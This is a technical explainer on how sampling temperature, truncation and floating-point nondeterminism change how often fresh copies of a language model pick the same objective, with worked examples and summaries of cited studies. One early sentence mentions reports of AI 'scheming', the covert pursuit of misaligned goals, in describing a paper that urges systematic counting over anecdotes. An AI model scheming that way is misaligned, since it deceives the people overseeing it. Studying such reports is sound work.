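# Sampling Temperature and Inference Nondeterminism in Experiments That Run Many Copies of One Language Model

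## Background: counting the same objective across fresh copies of a model

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, and in ordinary use it picks each piece partly at random. Two copies of one model can therefore start from the same prompt and write different things. In a repeated-instance experiment, researchers start many fresh copies from one prompt, let each run to its end, and compare what the copies do. Such experiments are most interesting when the prompt leaves the choice of activity open. If one copy responds to "Do what you want." by writing a password generator, it may have done so by chance, but if 80 out of 100 copies write one, the cause is probably something the copies share. Researchers usually hope that the shared cause is the model.

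An instance is one run of a model that starts from a given prompt with no memory of other runs. The recurrence rate of an objective is the share of instances in which it appears, so if password generators appear in 80 of 100 instances, their recurrence rate is 0.8. The word "instance" can mislead because it also suggests a machine. In *Where is the Mind?*, a paper on which entity connected with a language model could count as a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) distinguish the model itself (the function defined by its architecture and learned weights), the physical instance (a piece of hardware running the model for some time) and the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whatever hardware runs it). A repeated-instance experiment counts something close to virtual instances. Counting machines would not work, because one conversation can pass through servers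 in several cities and one processor can handle several conversations at once.

### Why one run is weak evidence

A single transcript shows that a model can do something but gives almost no idea of how often it would do it again. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares recent reports of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and the episode became famous as evidence that she could combine words. Nobody had worked out how often such a pair would turn up by chance. Opinion shifted only after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting them. Summerfield and colleagues accept that an anecdote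 can flag a risk. They also give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out, which could be cheating or an honest mistake, and only a record of many calls can show which.

Some researchers who study self-chosen activity now count how many copies of a model do the same thing. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, let six models do what they wanted, ran each three times, and found that some models followed the same broad pattern in all three runs. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put thirteen copies of one AI agent on a simulated island for thirty hours each, without a task. Eight of them reached the higher of the island's two summits. Twelve recorded the same trick of jumping while moving, while the thirteenth never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its time laying patterns on the ground. Each agent kept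 notes that survived an hourly reset, but no agent could see another's notes, so the experiment has thirteen instances regardless of how many hours each one lasted.

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) reports a larger experiment of 2,400 runs, with fifteen runs for every combination of ten models, four prompts and four simulated public-service workplaces. Under the open-ended prompts, the share of runs in which a model produced a document or set itself a task ranged from 0% for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B. All ten models ran with the same prompts and the same temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, so differences in prompts or temperature cannot explain the spread.

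Comparisons like this one need to exclude confounds, which are factors that change the count and whose effect could be mistaken for that of the cause under study. Memory is an easy confound to overlook. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent chose its own tasks over a series of runs and could store notes between them. When it failed to note that it had finished a task, it often set itself the same task in the next run. The number of repeats thus depended on the agent's notes as well as the model's tendencies, which is a good reason to start every instance with an empty memory. The choice of task also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, so every instance needs exactly the same prompt.

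### One step of text generation

Models read and write tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step, the model uses the context to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The context is all the text so far, including the prompt, the model's earlier output and any tool results. The software then turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the end of the context for the next step.

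Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four tokens. A customer-support agent has read the words "refund order please" and must produce the next token. The conversion from scores to probabilities raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

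Here z_i is the score of token i and p_i its probability. At temperature 1, which leaves the scores as they are, the case comes out like this:

| Candidate token | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Stretch of the line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 12.182 | 0.637 | 0 to 0.637 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 3.857 | 0.202 | 0.637 to 0.839 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.142 | 0.839 to 0.981 |
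| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.019 | 0.981 to 1 |

The last column shows how the draw works. The software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. For example, 0.50 gives "look up the order" and 0.70 gives "escalate the case".

A deterministic algorithm produces these pseudo-random numbers, and a number called the seed fixes their sequence. Two runs with the same seed and the same probabilities at every step will draw the same tokens. Greedy decoding involves no random draw because it always takes the highest-scoring token. Setting the temperature to zero is the usual way to request it. In the toy case, the model looks up the order in every run under greedy decoding, but does something else in about 36% of runs under sampling.

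The sampling settings include the seed, the temperature and any truncation rule, which discards unlikely tokens before the draw. They apply after the model has computed its scores. Computing the scores involves no deliberate randomness, so the same context and weights give identical scores if the same arithmetic is done in the same order. Servers do not always keep that order fixed, and rounding can then change the scores slightly.

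### From one token to a different project

Each token joins the context, so the choice of one token changes the probabilities at all later steps. The change is often trivial, but sometimes it redirects the rest of the text. A story that begins "Billy woke up in a hotel" will be quite different from one that begins "Billy woke up in a spaceship". Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call a token that redirects the text a forking token. To look for forking tokens, they took one answer from GPT-3.5, swapped in other likely tokens at each position, and generated a batch of new endings from each. In one question about film actors, the correct name remained the most likely answer until the 34th token, after which nearly all the probability moved to a wrong name. Some forks were at content words, as expected, but others were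 at punctuation marks.

Forks matter more in agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop by software that reads the model's output, carries out any tool call in it (such as a web search or a command that edits a file), and adds the result to the context. In the toy case above, one draw determines whether the agent checks an order or hands the customer to a human. If an agent has no assigned task, one draw might lead one run to start writing a program and another to start an essay. The two runs would then read different files, get different results and end with different projects.

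Runs split very early. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of software repairs. For one of the agents, at temperature 1, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token. In another pair, run at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. Because the temperature was zero, a difference in the computed scores must have caused the split. The first run searched a single file, put its repair in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

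This pair shows that a small early difference can decide an outcome, but not how often that happens, and two other studies suggest caution. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) tested whether failed runs go wrong because of a single bad tool call near the start. Runs that left the usual path early were already following it less closely before that call, which fits gradual drift better than a sudden fork. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated identical requests and found that agents mostly used the same tools in the same order (an average consistency score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect) but varied more in the details they passed to the tools (0.69). This variation in details was not significantly related to success.

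These findings are compatible with early splitting. Nearly all pairs of runs differ somewhere in their first few dozen tokens, and many then do much the same thing in different words. However, both cautionary studies gave the agents a task, which tends to lead them to the same actions even when their wording differs. An agent that chooses its own objective lacks this constraint, at least until it has chosen, so early differences may well matter more. Either way, a repeated-instance experiment has to compare objectives, because comparing raw text would show differences almost everywhere.

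### A running example

Suppose an agent's prompt lets it do whatever it likes, and at temperature 1 it chooses to write a small program (objective A) with probability 0.6, an essay on its own nature (B) with probability 0.3, or a catalogue of the files it can see (C) with probability 0.1. For simplicity, assume that a single token determines the choice, though in practice the choice may build up over many tokens.

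A researcher who runs this agent once has a 10% chance of seeing C and might wrongly conclude that the agent usually chooses it. Three runs can also mislead. If the instances are independent (roughly, if one run's draws carry no information about another's), all three choose the same objective with probability 0.6³ + 0.3³ + 0.1³ = 0.244. About a quarter of three-run experiments would therefore show perfect agreement, even though the agent chooses something other than A 40% of the time. With 100 instances, A appears about 60 times, and the count falls outside the range from 50 to 70 only about 3% of the time. A sample of that size gives a usable estimate of the recurrence rate for this prompt and these settings.

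### Where two runs can diverge

The draw is only one place where two runs of the same agent can part. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation into layers, according to where in the system a difference enters. They list six, of which the last, the consequences for a business process, collects differences from the other five. Those five are:

| Layer | What can differ between two runs | How an experimenter can control it |
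|---|---|---|
| Token draw | The token picked from the same probabilities | Fix the seed, the decoding software and the context |
| Model computation and serving | The scores, through rounding, the mix of requests on the server, or a change of model version | Hard on a commercial service, where a seed does not help; partly possible on one's own hardware |
| Context construction | The text that reaches the model: retrieved documents, memory, the list of tools | Freeze the context or replay a recorded one |
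| Parsing and orchestration | How the software reads the output, and when it retries or gives up | Fix the software version, its rules and its time limits |
| Tools and environment | What comes back from web pages, databases, files, the clock or other people | Use snapshots or recorded responses |

The discussion below covers the token draw and the model's computation, and holds the other three layers fixed, which takes some care. In the workplaces that Kozachek and Srivastava built, no file changes unless the agent changes it, no colleague replies and no timer goes off, so a document that the agent writes at turn 30 cannot be a response to something that arrived at turn 29. They note that this makes an agent that would act when events prompt it look more passive than it might be in a real office. The software around the model must be controlled with the same care. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents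 Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes running at least two models under at least two such software layers, while keeping the task order, execution environment, scoring script, interface parameters and stopping rules constant.

The token draw is a different kind of problem because an experimenter cannot simply hold it fixed. If all 100 instances used the same seed and the scores never varied, the result would be one run copied 100 times. The draws have to vary, and the sampling settings determine how much they can vary.

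Suppose a second team runs the agent from the example with the same prompt, tools and files, and finds objective A in 97 of 100 instances. If the expected count is 60, chance variation in sampling would almost never produce 97. How much of the result is due to the model, and how much to the settings?

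## How temperature and truncation change the recurrence rate

The sampling settings alone could explain the second team's 97 out of 100. If the first team sampled at temperature 1 and the second at temperature 0.2, their counts would differ by about this much even with the same model, prompt, tools and files.

### What temperature does to the probabilities

Temperature, written T, is the number that divides the model's token scores before they become probabilities. It enters the conversion formula like this:

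p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, which moves probability towards the most likely token, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and moves probability towards unlikely tokens.

An experimenter who knows the probabilities at temperature 1 can work out the rest without seeing any scores. Dividing a score by T before taking the exponential gives the same result as taking the exponential first and raising it to the power 1/T. Each exponential also equals the token's probability at temperature 1 times a total that is the same for every token, so the total cancels:

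p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

In other words, temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the running example's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These add up to 0.46, and A's new share is 0.36 / 0.46, or 78%. If a single token decides the objective, the full picture looks like this:

| Temperature | A (program) | B (essay) | C (catalogue) | Chance that two instances agree |
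|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.01% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The last column is the sum of the squared probabilities. At temperature 1, two independent instances both choose A with probability 0.36, both choose B with probability 0.09 and both choose C with probability 0.01, for a total of 0.46. The bottom row uses greedy decoding because the formula would divide by zero there. The formula also approaches greedy decoding as T shrinks.

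Temperature changes the odds between tokens but not their ranking. A is twice as likely as B at temperature 1, but 32 times as likely (2 to the power 5) at temperature 0.2. Similarly, A goes from 6 times as likely as C to 7,776 times as likely. A rare objective like C will almost certainly appear among a hundred instances at temperature 1, but has about a 1% chance of appearing among a hundred at temperature 0.2. Small experiments also look more consistent at low temperature, since three instances all agree 91% of the time at 0.2, compared with 24% at temperature 1.

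Some researchers lower the temperature because they regard the variation as noise. *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) includes a pilot study in which agents with different written personas answered a classic question about risky choices. The researchers set the temperature to 0.25 to minimise randomness, asked each question ten times, and counted how often each answer came up. This is a reasonable way to compare models at one common setting, but the frequencies apply only to temperature 0.25. At that temperature, a choice with a 60% share in the running example would appear 94% of the time.

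### Truncation rules

Even a good model gives a little probability to thousands of tokens that make no sense in context, and over a long text some of them will come up. Truncation removes such tokens, and the software then rescales the probabilities of those that remain. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) sets out the common rules side by side:

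- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set, counting from the top, whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's probability.

In the running example at temperature 1, top-p with p set to 0.85 keeps A and B and discards C, because A alone has a probability of 0.6 and A and B together have 0.9. After rescaling, A has a probability of 0.67 and B has 0.33. With p set to 0.5, top-p keeps only A, so every instance chooses A.

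Min-p with a fraction of 0.2 would set the threshold at 0.12 (a fifth of A's 0.6) and would also discard C. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced this rule to make truncation stricter when the model strongly favours one token and looser when it does not. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 0.09 if the top token has a probability of 0.9, so few other tokens remain. If the top token has a probability of only 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.01 and many more remain.

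Truncation can therefore produce perfect agreement at temperature 1. If a paper reports the temperature but omits a top-p of 0.5, readers will mistake a 100% recurrence rate for a property of the model, when A's probability was only 60%. Truncation can also hide rare objectives more thoroughly than a low temperature. At temperature 0.2, C would still appear about once in 8,000 instances, but with a top-p of 0.85 it would never appear.

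Top-p truncation applies at every token, so small cuts can add up. Google's developer documentation for Gemini models gives 0.95 as the default top-p, which removes at most 5% of the probability at each step. If every step lost the full 5%, the texts that could still occur after 100 tokens would have had a combined probability of only 0.6% before truncation. Many steps lose far less because one token is nearly certain. Still, truncation could unintentionally remove an objective from the results if it depends on an unusual word early on.

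### Why the order matters

Software can apply the temperature before the truncation rule or after it. The order makes no difference to top-k, because temperature does not change the ranking. Top-p and min-p depend on the probabilities themselves, so applying temperature first can change which tokens they keep.

Two teams could truthfully report the same temperature and top-p but get different recurrence rates if their software applies the two settings in different orders. Suppose the running example uses a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.5. If the software truncates first, it keeps only A, because A's 60% probability already exceeds the 50% threshold. The temperature then has no effect, and A's recurrence rate is 100%. If the software applies the temperature first, A's probability drops to 47%, so the software keeps B as well, and A's recurrence rate is 59%.

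The same problem occurs with less extreme settings, such as a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.95. Truncating first keeps all three objectives, and the temperature then gives A a probability of 97%. Applying the temperature first puts A above 0.95, so top-p discards the other two objectives and A appears in all 100 instances.

A temperature of T raises the ratio between a token's probability and the top token's to the power 1/T. Applying temperature before min-p with a threshold of m therefore keeps the same tokens as applying min-p first with a threshold of m to the power T. At temperature 2, for example, a min-p of 0.2 applied after temperature keeps the same tokens as a min-p of 0.04 applied before it.

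Documentation sometimes gives the order in which truncation and temperature are applied. Google's *Experiment with parameter values*, which dates from the Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 models, describes applying top-k first, then top-p, then temperature. With that order, raising the temperature cannot restore a token that truncation has removed, so a researcher who raises it while keeping a strict top-p may wrongly conclude that the model can produce little variety.

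A truncation rule can be designed to keep the same tokens whether it runs before or after temperature is applied. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes one that sorts the raw scores and cuts at a steep drop near the top. It measures each drop as a share of the distance between the highest and lowest scores. Dividing all the scores by the same temperature changes the drop and the distance by the same factor, so the cut stays in the same place.

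### Objectives that take more than one token

An agent rarely settles on an objective in one token. It may write several paragraphs of reasoning first, and the one-token formula then no longer works, because temperature affects every token of that reasoning as well as the words that state the choice.

Temperature does not rescale an objective's recurrence rate in the same way that it rescales the probability of a single token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the text before it. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and divides by the sum of the results for all possible next tokens. That sum depends on the preceding text, so it generally does not cancel when the probabilities of two whole texts are compared. The recurrence rate of an objective is also a sum over all the texts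 that lead to it, and raising each term to a power before adding does not give the same result as raising the whole sum to that power.

A small extension of the running example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the agent first writes one of two opening thoughts, each with probability 0.5. After a thought about being useful, it chooses A, B or C with probability 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. After a thought about its own situation, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.55 and 0.15. Averaged over the two thoughts, this agent has the familiar 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, so a researcher who counted objectives at that setting could not tell it from the one-token agent. At other temperatures the two come apart:

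| Temperature | A's share when one token decides | A's share when a thought comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 52% |

Low temperature makes the agent's choice after each thought nearly certain, but the thoughts themselves have equal probabilities, and no temperature can separate two equal numbers. About half the instances therefore end with A and almost all the others with B. The chance that two instances agree at temperature 0.2 is 0.50 here, compared with 0.94 in the one-token case. (If the second thought were even slightly likelier than the first, greedy decoding would give B every time, although A is the majority choice at temperature 1.)

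If a model's answer is longer than one token, a researcher therefore cannot calculate its recurrence rate at one temperature from its rate at another, and has to run the experiment at the new temperature. The formula is exact for single-token answers, and for longer ones it is still a good guide to how sensitive the result might be.

### What happened when researchers varied the temperature

Several studies have done so, mostly to check whether models can stand in for human participants. Their results seem to conflict at first.

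Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, found that temperature had almost no effect on the model's answers. They took sentences such as "Mike can bake a cake", added "even" or "only", and asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate the person's ability from 1 to 5. The main experiment used 60 sentences, four layouts of the rating scale and 20 runs of each prompt at temperature 1, for 4,800 answers. Every sentence with "only" received a 5 in every run, while human participants averaged 4.31. They then tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on a subset of the sentences, with 20 samples for each item, condition and temperature, and the answers remained highly stable. Their explanation is that temperature can only spread out probability that the model already gives to other answers. If one answer has nearly all the probability, more sampling mostly returns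 that answer.

The formula supports this explanation. If one answer had 99.9% of the probability at temperature 1 and a single alternative had the rest, the first answer would still have 97% at temperature 2. The result depends on the number of alternatives, though. If a hundred tokens shared the remaining 0.1% equally, the first answer would drop to 76%, because the square root enlarges each of their small probabilities.

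*CoBRA* also reports a very small effect. The toolkit adjusts an agent until it shows a chosen amount of a cognitive bias, such as deference to authority. After their pilot, Liu and colleagues tested one model, Mistral, on questions adapted from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, at ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. The results for all 45 pairs of temperatures were equivalent to within half a point on a five-point scale, and temperature explained only 0.5 to 1.2% of the total variance in behaviour. However, the researchers also deliberately varied the strength of the bias at each temperature, which added so much variance that temperature's share would have looked small even if its effect had been moderate.

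Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, compared temperatures 0.1 and 1.0 on three open-weight models. Each model read simulated social media feeds in which one claim kept reappearing, then rated that claim and some new ones on a seven-point scale. The full experiment, which included a fourth model, produced 336,000 ratings. For a claim that a model would otherwise rate as neutral, the estimated effect of repetition on the claim's truth rating differed by at most 0.047 points between the two temperatures.

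Both of these studies compare averages, and an average can stay the same while a recurrence rate changes. Suppose a model answers 2, 3 and 4 equally often at a high temperature and always answers 3 at a low one. Its average is 3 at both temperatures, but the answer 3 appears in a third of runs at the high temperature and in all of them at the low one. Evidence that averages are stable is therefore useful to a researcher who wants to compare groups, but much less reassuring to one who wants to count how often the same objective appears.

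In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave language models the tasks from nine published studies of how people make business decisions, such as how much stock to order or how high to bid. To test temperature, they ran Qwen-32B at nine temperatures from 0.5 to 4.0, with 16 truncation settings at each, which took more than four million calls. In most of the studies, the simulated participants confirmed the original hypothesis at a similar rate across temperatures. Three supply-chain and auction studies were exceptions. In a fourth study, on queues, the model matched the human result only at temperatures above the default.

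The spread of individual decisions was much more sensitive to temperature. In a stock-ordering task, the model's orders clustered on a few quantities at temperature 0.5 and covered a wider range at 1.0 and 1.5, closer to what people do. Zhang and colleagues reduced the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human one by 12 to 76%, depending on the study, by tuning temperature and truncation together. The best temperature differed between studies, so one setting would not have worked for all of them.

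At temperatures above 1.5, the model often failed to give a usable answer, as one would expect from the arithmetic about a hundred small rivals. The researchers allowed three attempts per question and excluded simulations in which all three failed. The same policy would be risky in a repeated-instance experiment. If instances that start writing an essay fail more often than instances that start writing a program, excluding the failures would raise the program's recurrence rate. The results should therefore include the number of excluded instances.

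*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) reports the most mixed findings. The study asked six models for a random number in seven languages, using three number ranges and six temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, with 100 calls for each combination and 75,600 in total. When asked in Chinese for a number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini gave one value at temperature 0.1 and six values at 2.0. When asked in Spanish for a number from 1 to 5, Phi-4 gave only 3 and 4 at every temperature.

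The language of the prompt also affected the recurrence rate. At temperature 2, Gemini 2.0 picked 7 from the range 1 to 10 in all 100 of its English runs, 54 of its Spanish runs and 34 of its Japanese runs. This suggests that 7 has nearly all the probability after the English prompt and a much smaller share after the Japanese one, so sensitivity to temperature seems to depend on both the model and the prompt.

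One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, wrote out long reasoning before it answered. In a single call it might consider up to about 40 numbers, imagine rolling dice, or try to take digits from π. The number it finally gave often differed from the one its reasoning had settled on. It still had strong favourites, choosing 3 most of the time from the range 1 to 5. Two runs can therefore sample very different reasoning and still give the same answer.

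Some of these results are hard to reconcile with the formula. At temperature 0.1, the formula raises each probability to the 10th power, so a number twice as likely as another at temperature 1 becomes 1,024 times as likely. Almost any model should then repeat itself. But the most evenly spread answers in the 1-to-5 range came from Llama 3.1 8B in Spanish at temperature 0.1, and neither Llama nor Mistral changed much between the lowest and highest temperatures. Coronado-Blázquez ran Llama, Mistral, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 on a local computer with the program Ollama, while the two models that responded most clearly to temperature ran on their developers' services. One possible explanation is that the temperature setting never took effect in the local runs, in which case Phi-4's two persistent numbers are not evidence about the effect of temperature.

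Apart from that puzzle, the studies are consistent. Temperature has little effect when one answer has nearly all the probability and a large effect when several answers share it. In a choice between two options, an option with a 55% probability at temperature 1 would have 73% at temperature 0.2, and one with 75% would have more than 99%. An option that starts at 99.9% has almost no room to rise. Raising the temperature to 2 would lower these three probabilities to 53%, 63% and 97%.

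An objective that recurs in 60 of 100 instances is therefore in the sensitive range, and its recurrence rate means little without the settings. If an objective recurs in every instance at temperature 1 without truncation, the recurrence is less likely to be a product of the settings. Self-chosen goals can fall into either group. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) found little variability between instances of the same model when five models chose which potions to brew in a text game. The experiment used temperature 1 and, where the setting applied, a top-p of 1, so neither a low temperature nor top-p can explain the agreement.

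### Who controls the settings

All of this assumes that researchers can choose the temperature, and with many commercial models they no longer can. Molinaro and colleagues had to run GPT-5 at temperature 1 because OpenAI fixes it at that value. Bouleimen and colleagues faced the same restriction with GPT-5-nano, so they could compare temperatures only on their other three models.

Anthropic removed the temperature, top-p and top-k settings in stages. It told developers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. Requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error if they set any of the three to a value other than the default. For Anthropic's newest models, the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says developers should leave out all three settings and that some values cause an error.

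According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature and top-p from requests to GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. A researcher can therefore vary the temperature only on the first three, and only after switching off the reasoning that might shape the choice of objective. With reasoning on, OpenAI also withholds token probabilities, so the researcher has to estimate how close a choice was by running many instances.

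Google's guidance differs between models of the same generation. According to a July 2026 post on Vincent Schmalbach's developer blog, which summarises Google's migration guide, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept all three settings but ignore them. The sample code for Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's *Content generation parameters* sets a temperature of 0, a top-p of 0.95, a top-k of 20 and a seed, but this does not prove that the model uses them.

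A service that accepts a setting and ignores it is more dangerous than one that returns an error, because a researcher who gets an error knows the setting is unavailable. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many developers' models, drops the temperature from requests to Claude Opus 4.7, and the requests still succeed. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same treatment for Claude Sonnet 5.

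If a team ran the example agent through such a service at "temperature 0.2" and again at "temperature 1", both sets of instances would use the provider's default. The team would find A about equally often in each and might report that the recurrence rate is robust to temperature. A temperature sweep is a good test of a result only if the setting takes effect. A team can check this quickly by repeatedly asking the model a question that gets varied answers at temperature 1, then doing the same at a temperature near zero. If the answers stay just as varied, the setting is probably not working.

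One advantage of fixed settings for replication is that two teams using the same model cannot accidentally choose different temperatures. They can still differ in other settings, such as Anthropic's effort level, which controls how deeply a model thinks before it answers. The default is "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5 but "high" for Claude Fable 5.2, so a team that switches between them without setting the level also changes the amount of reasoning. To vary the temperature freely, researchers mostly need open-weight models, which nearly all of the temperature comparisons above used.

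## Why reruns differ at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, so all instances given the same prompt should produce the same text. On most servers they do not, because the token scores vary slightly between runs of the same input, and occasionally a different token scores highest. This variation, called numerical nondeterminism, comes from rounding and from the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

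### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round away the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

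Language models commonly run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with slightly less than three decimal digits of precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 separately gives a total of 1, because each is less than half the gap and is rounded away. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same answer for these numbers, but not for all numbers.

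A language model multiplies large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum of thousands of products. These products can be added in many different orders, and the order can change the total. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He took eight numbers whose true total is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders. He got 102 different totals, all close to zero.

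### From server load to a different word

This would not matter if the software always added numbers in the same order, but the order depends partly on how busy the server is. A server processes many people's requests together in batches, because the GPU (the chip that does the arithmetic) is most efficient when it does many calculations at once. Small programs on the GPU, called kernels, divide up the work according to the size of the batch. In a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can add whole sums from beginning to end. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add their partial results. This changes the order of addition, which may change the last digits of the result.

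For a single instance, other people's traffic affects the batch size, which affects the order of addition, which slightly shifts the scores. The same token nearly always still has the highest score. But at a near-tie, where the two highest scores are so close that a rounding difference can swap them, a different token can win. That token joins the context, and the model computes every later score from a different text.

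Yuan and colleagues show one such swap between two BF16 runs on the same question. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the second, "have" was ahead, 46.65% to 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities implies a gap of 0.125 between the two scores, which is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32, so a single rounding step may have been enough to close the gap.

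Ordinary kernels lack batch invariance, which means the scores they compute for a request can depend on which other requests the server processes with it.

### Why thread timing is not the main cause

Timing differences between GPU cores are a common explanation for why reruns differ, but according to Thinking Machines Lab they are usually not the cause. A GPU runs thousands of calculations at once, and some kernels add each result to the total as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on which core finishes first. The kernels that compute a language model's scores usually don't work this way, because programmers have found ways to fix the order with little overhead.

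Two short tests support this. In the first, a GPU repeated the same multiplication of two large BF16 tables 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit. If timing affected the order of addition, some results should have differed. The second test multiplied one row of numbers by a table, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose individual terms could be as large as a million. Each calculation gives the same answer whenever it is repeated on the same system, so the difference comes from the batch size.

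A server can therefore be deterministic as a whole and still look random to each of its users. If the same requests arrived in the same groups, they would get the same answers. A researcher who sends 100 requests to a commercial service cannot control the rest of the traffic.

Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the order of addition to thread scheduling. Their experiments cannot settle the question, because they compare runs with different hardware or batch sizes, which would change the order under either explanation. Patodiya (2026) provides better evidence in *Same Request, Different Answer*, having sent requests to a server one at a time. With the server's reuse of earlier work switched off, 800 agent episodes repeated exactly, down to the probability of each of 277,280 tokens. The GPU was still running many calculations at once, so if thread scheduling set the order, it should have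 caused at least a few differences. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues also attribute the problem to changing batches and to kernels whose order of addition depends on batch size.

Thinking Machines Lab then tested the batch explanation on a full-size model, the open-weight Qwen3-235B. It ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 completions continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Most of the splitting must therefore have happened later, among those 992. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

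### How close a near-tie has to be

Patodiya's records show how small the gap between the top two scores must be before rounding can swap them. The table compares two mathematically equivalent ways of computing the scores for a model with weights stored in a four-bit format. The middle column converts the gap into relative probability at temperature 1.

| Gap between the top two scores | How much likelier the top token is | Positions where the token changed |
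|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Up to 1.01 times | 2 of 3 |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 1.01 to 1.03 times | 3 of 6 |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 1.03 to 1.1 times | 14 of 33 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.1 to 1.35 times | 22 of 90 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 1.35 to 2.7 times | 20 of 246 |
| 1 to 3 | 2.7 to 20 times | 4 of 629 |
| Above 3 | More than 20 times | 0 of 8,038 |

With 16-bit weights, the gap has to be smaller for a swap to happen. The median shift in the gap was 0.028, compared with 0.16 for four-bit weights, and half of all swaps happened at gaps below 0.037.

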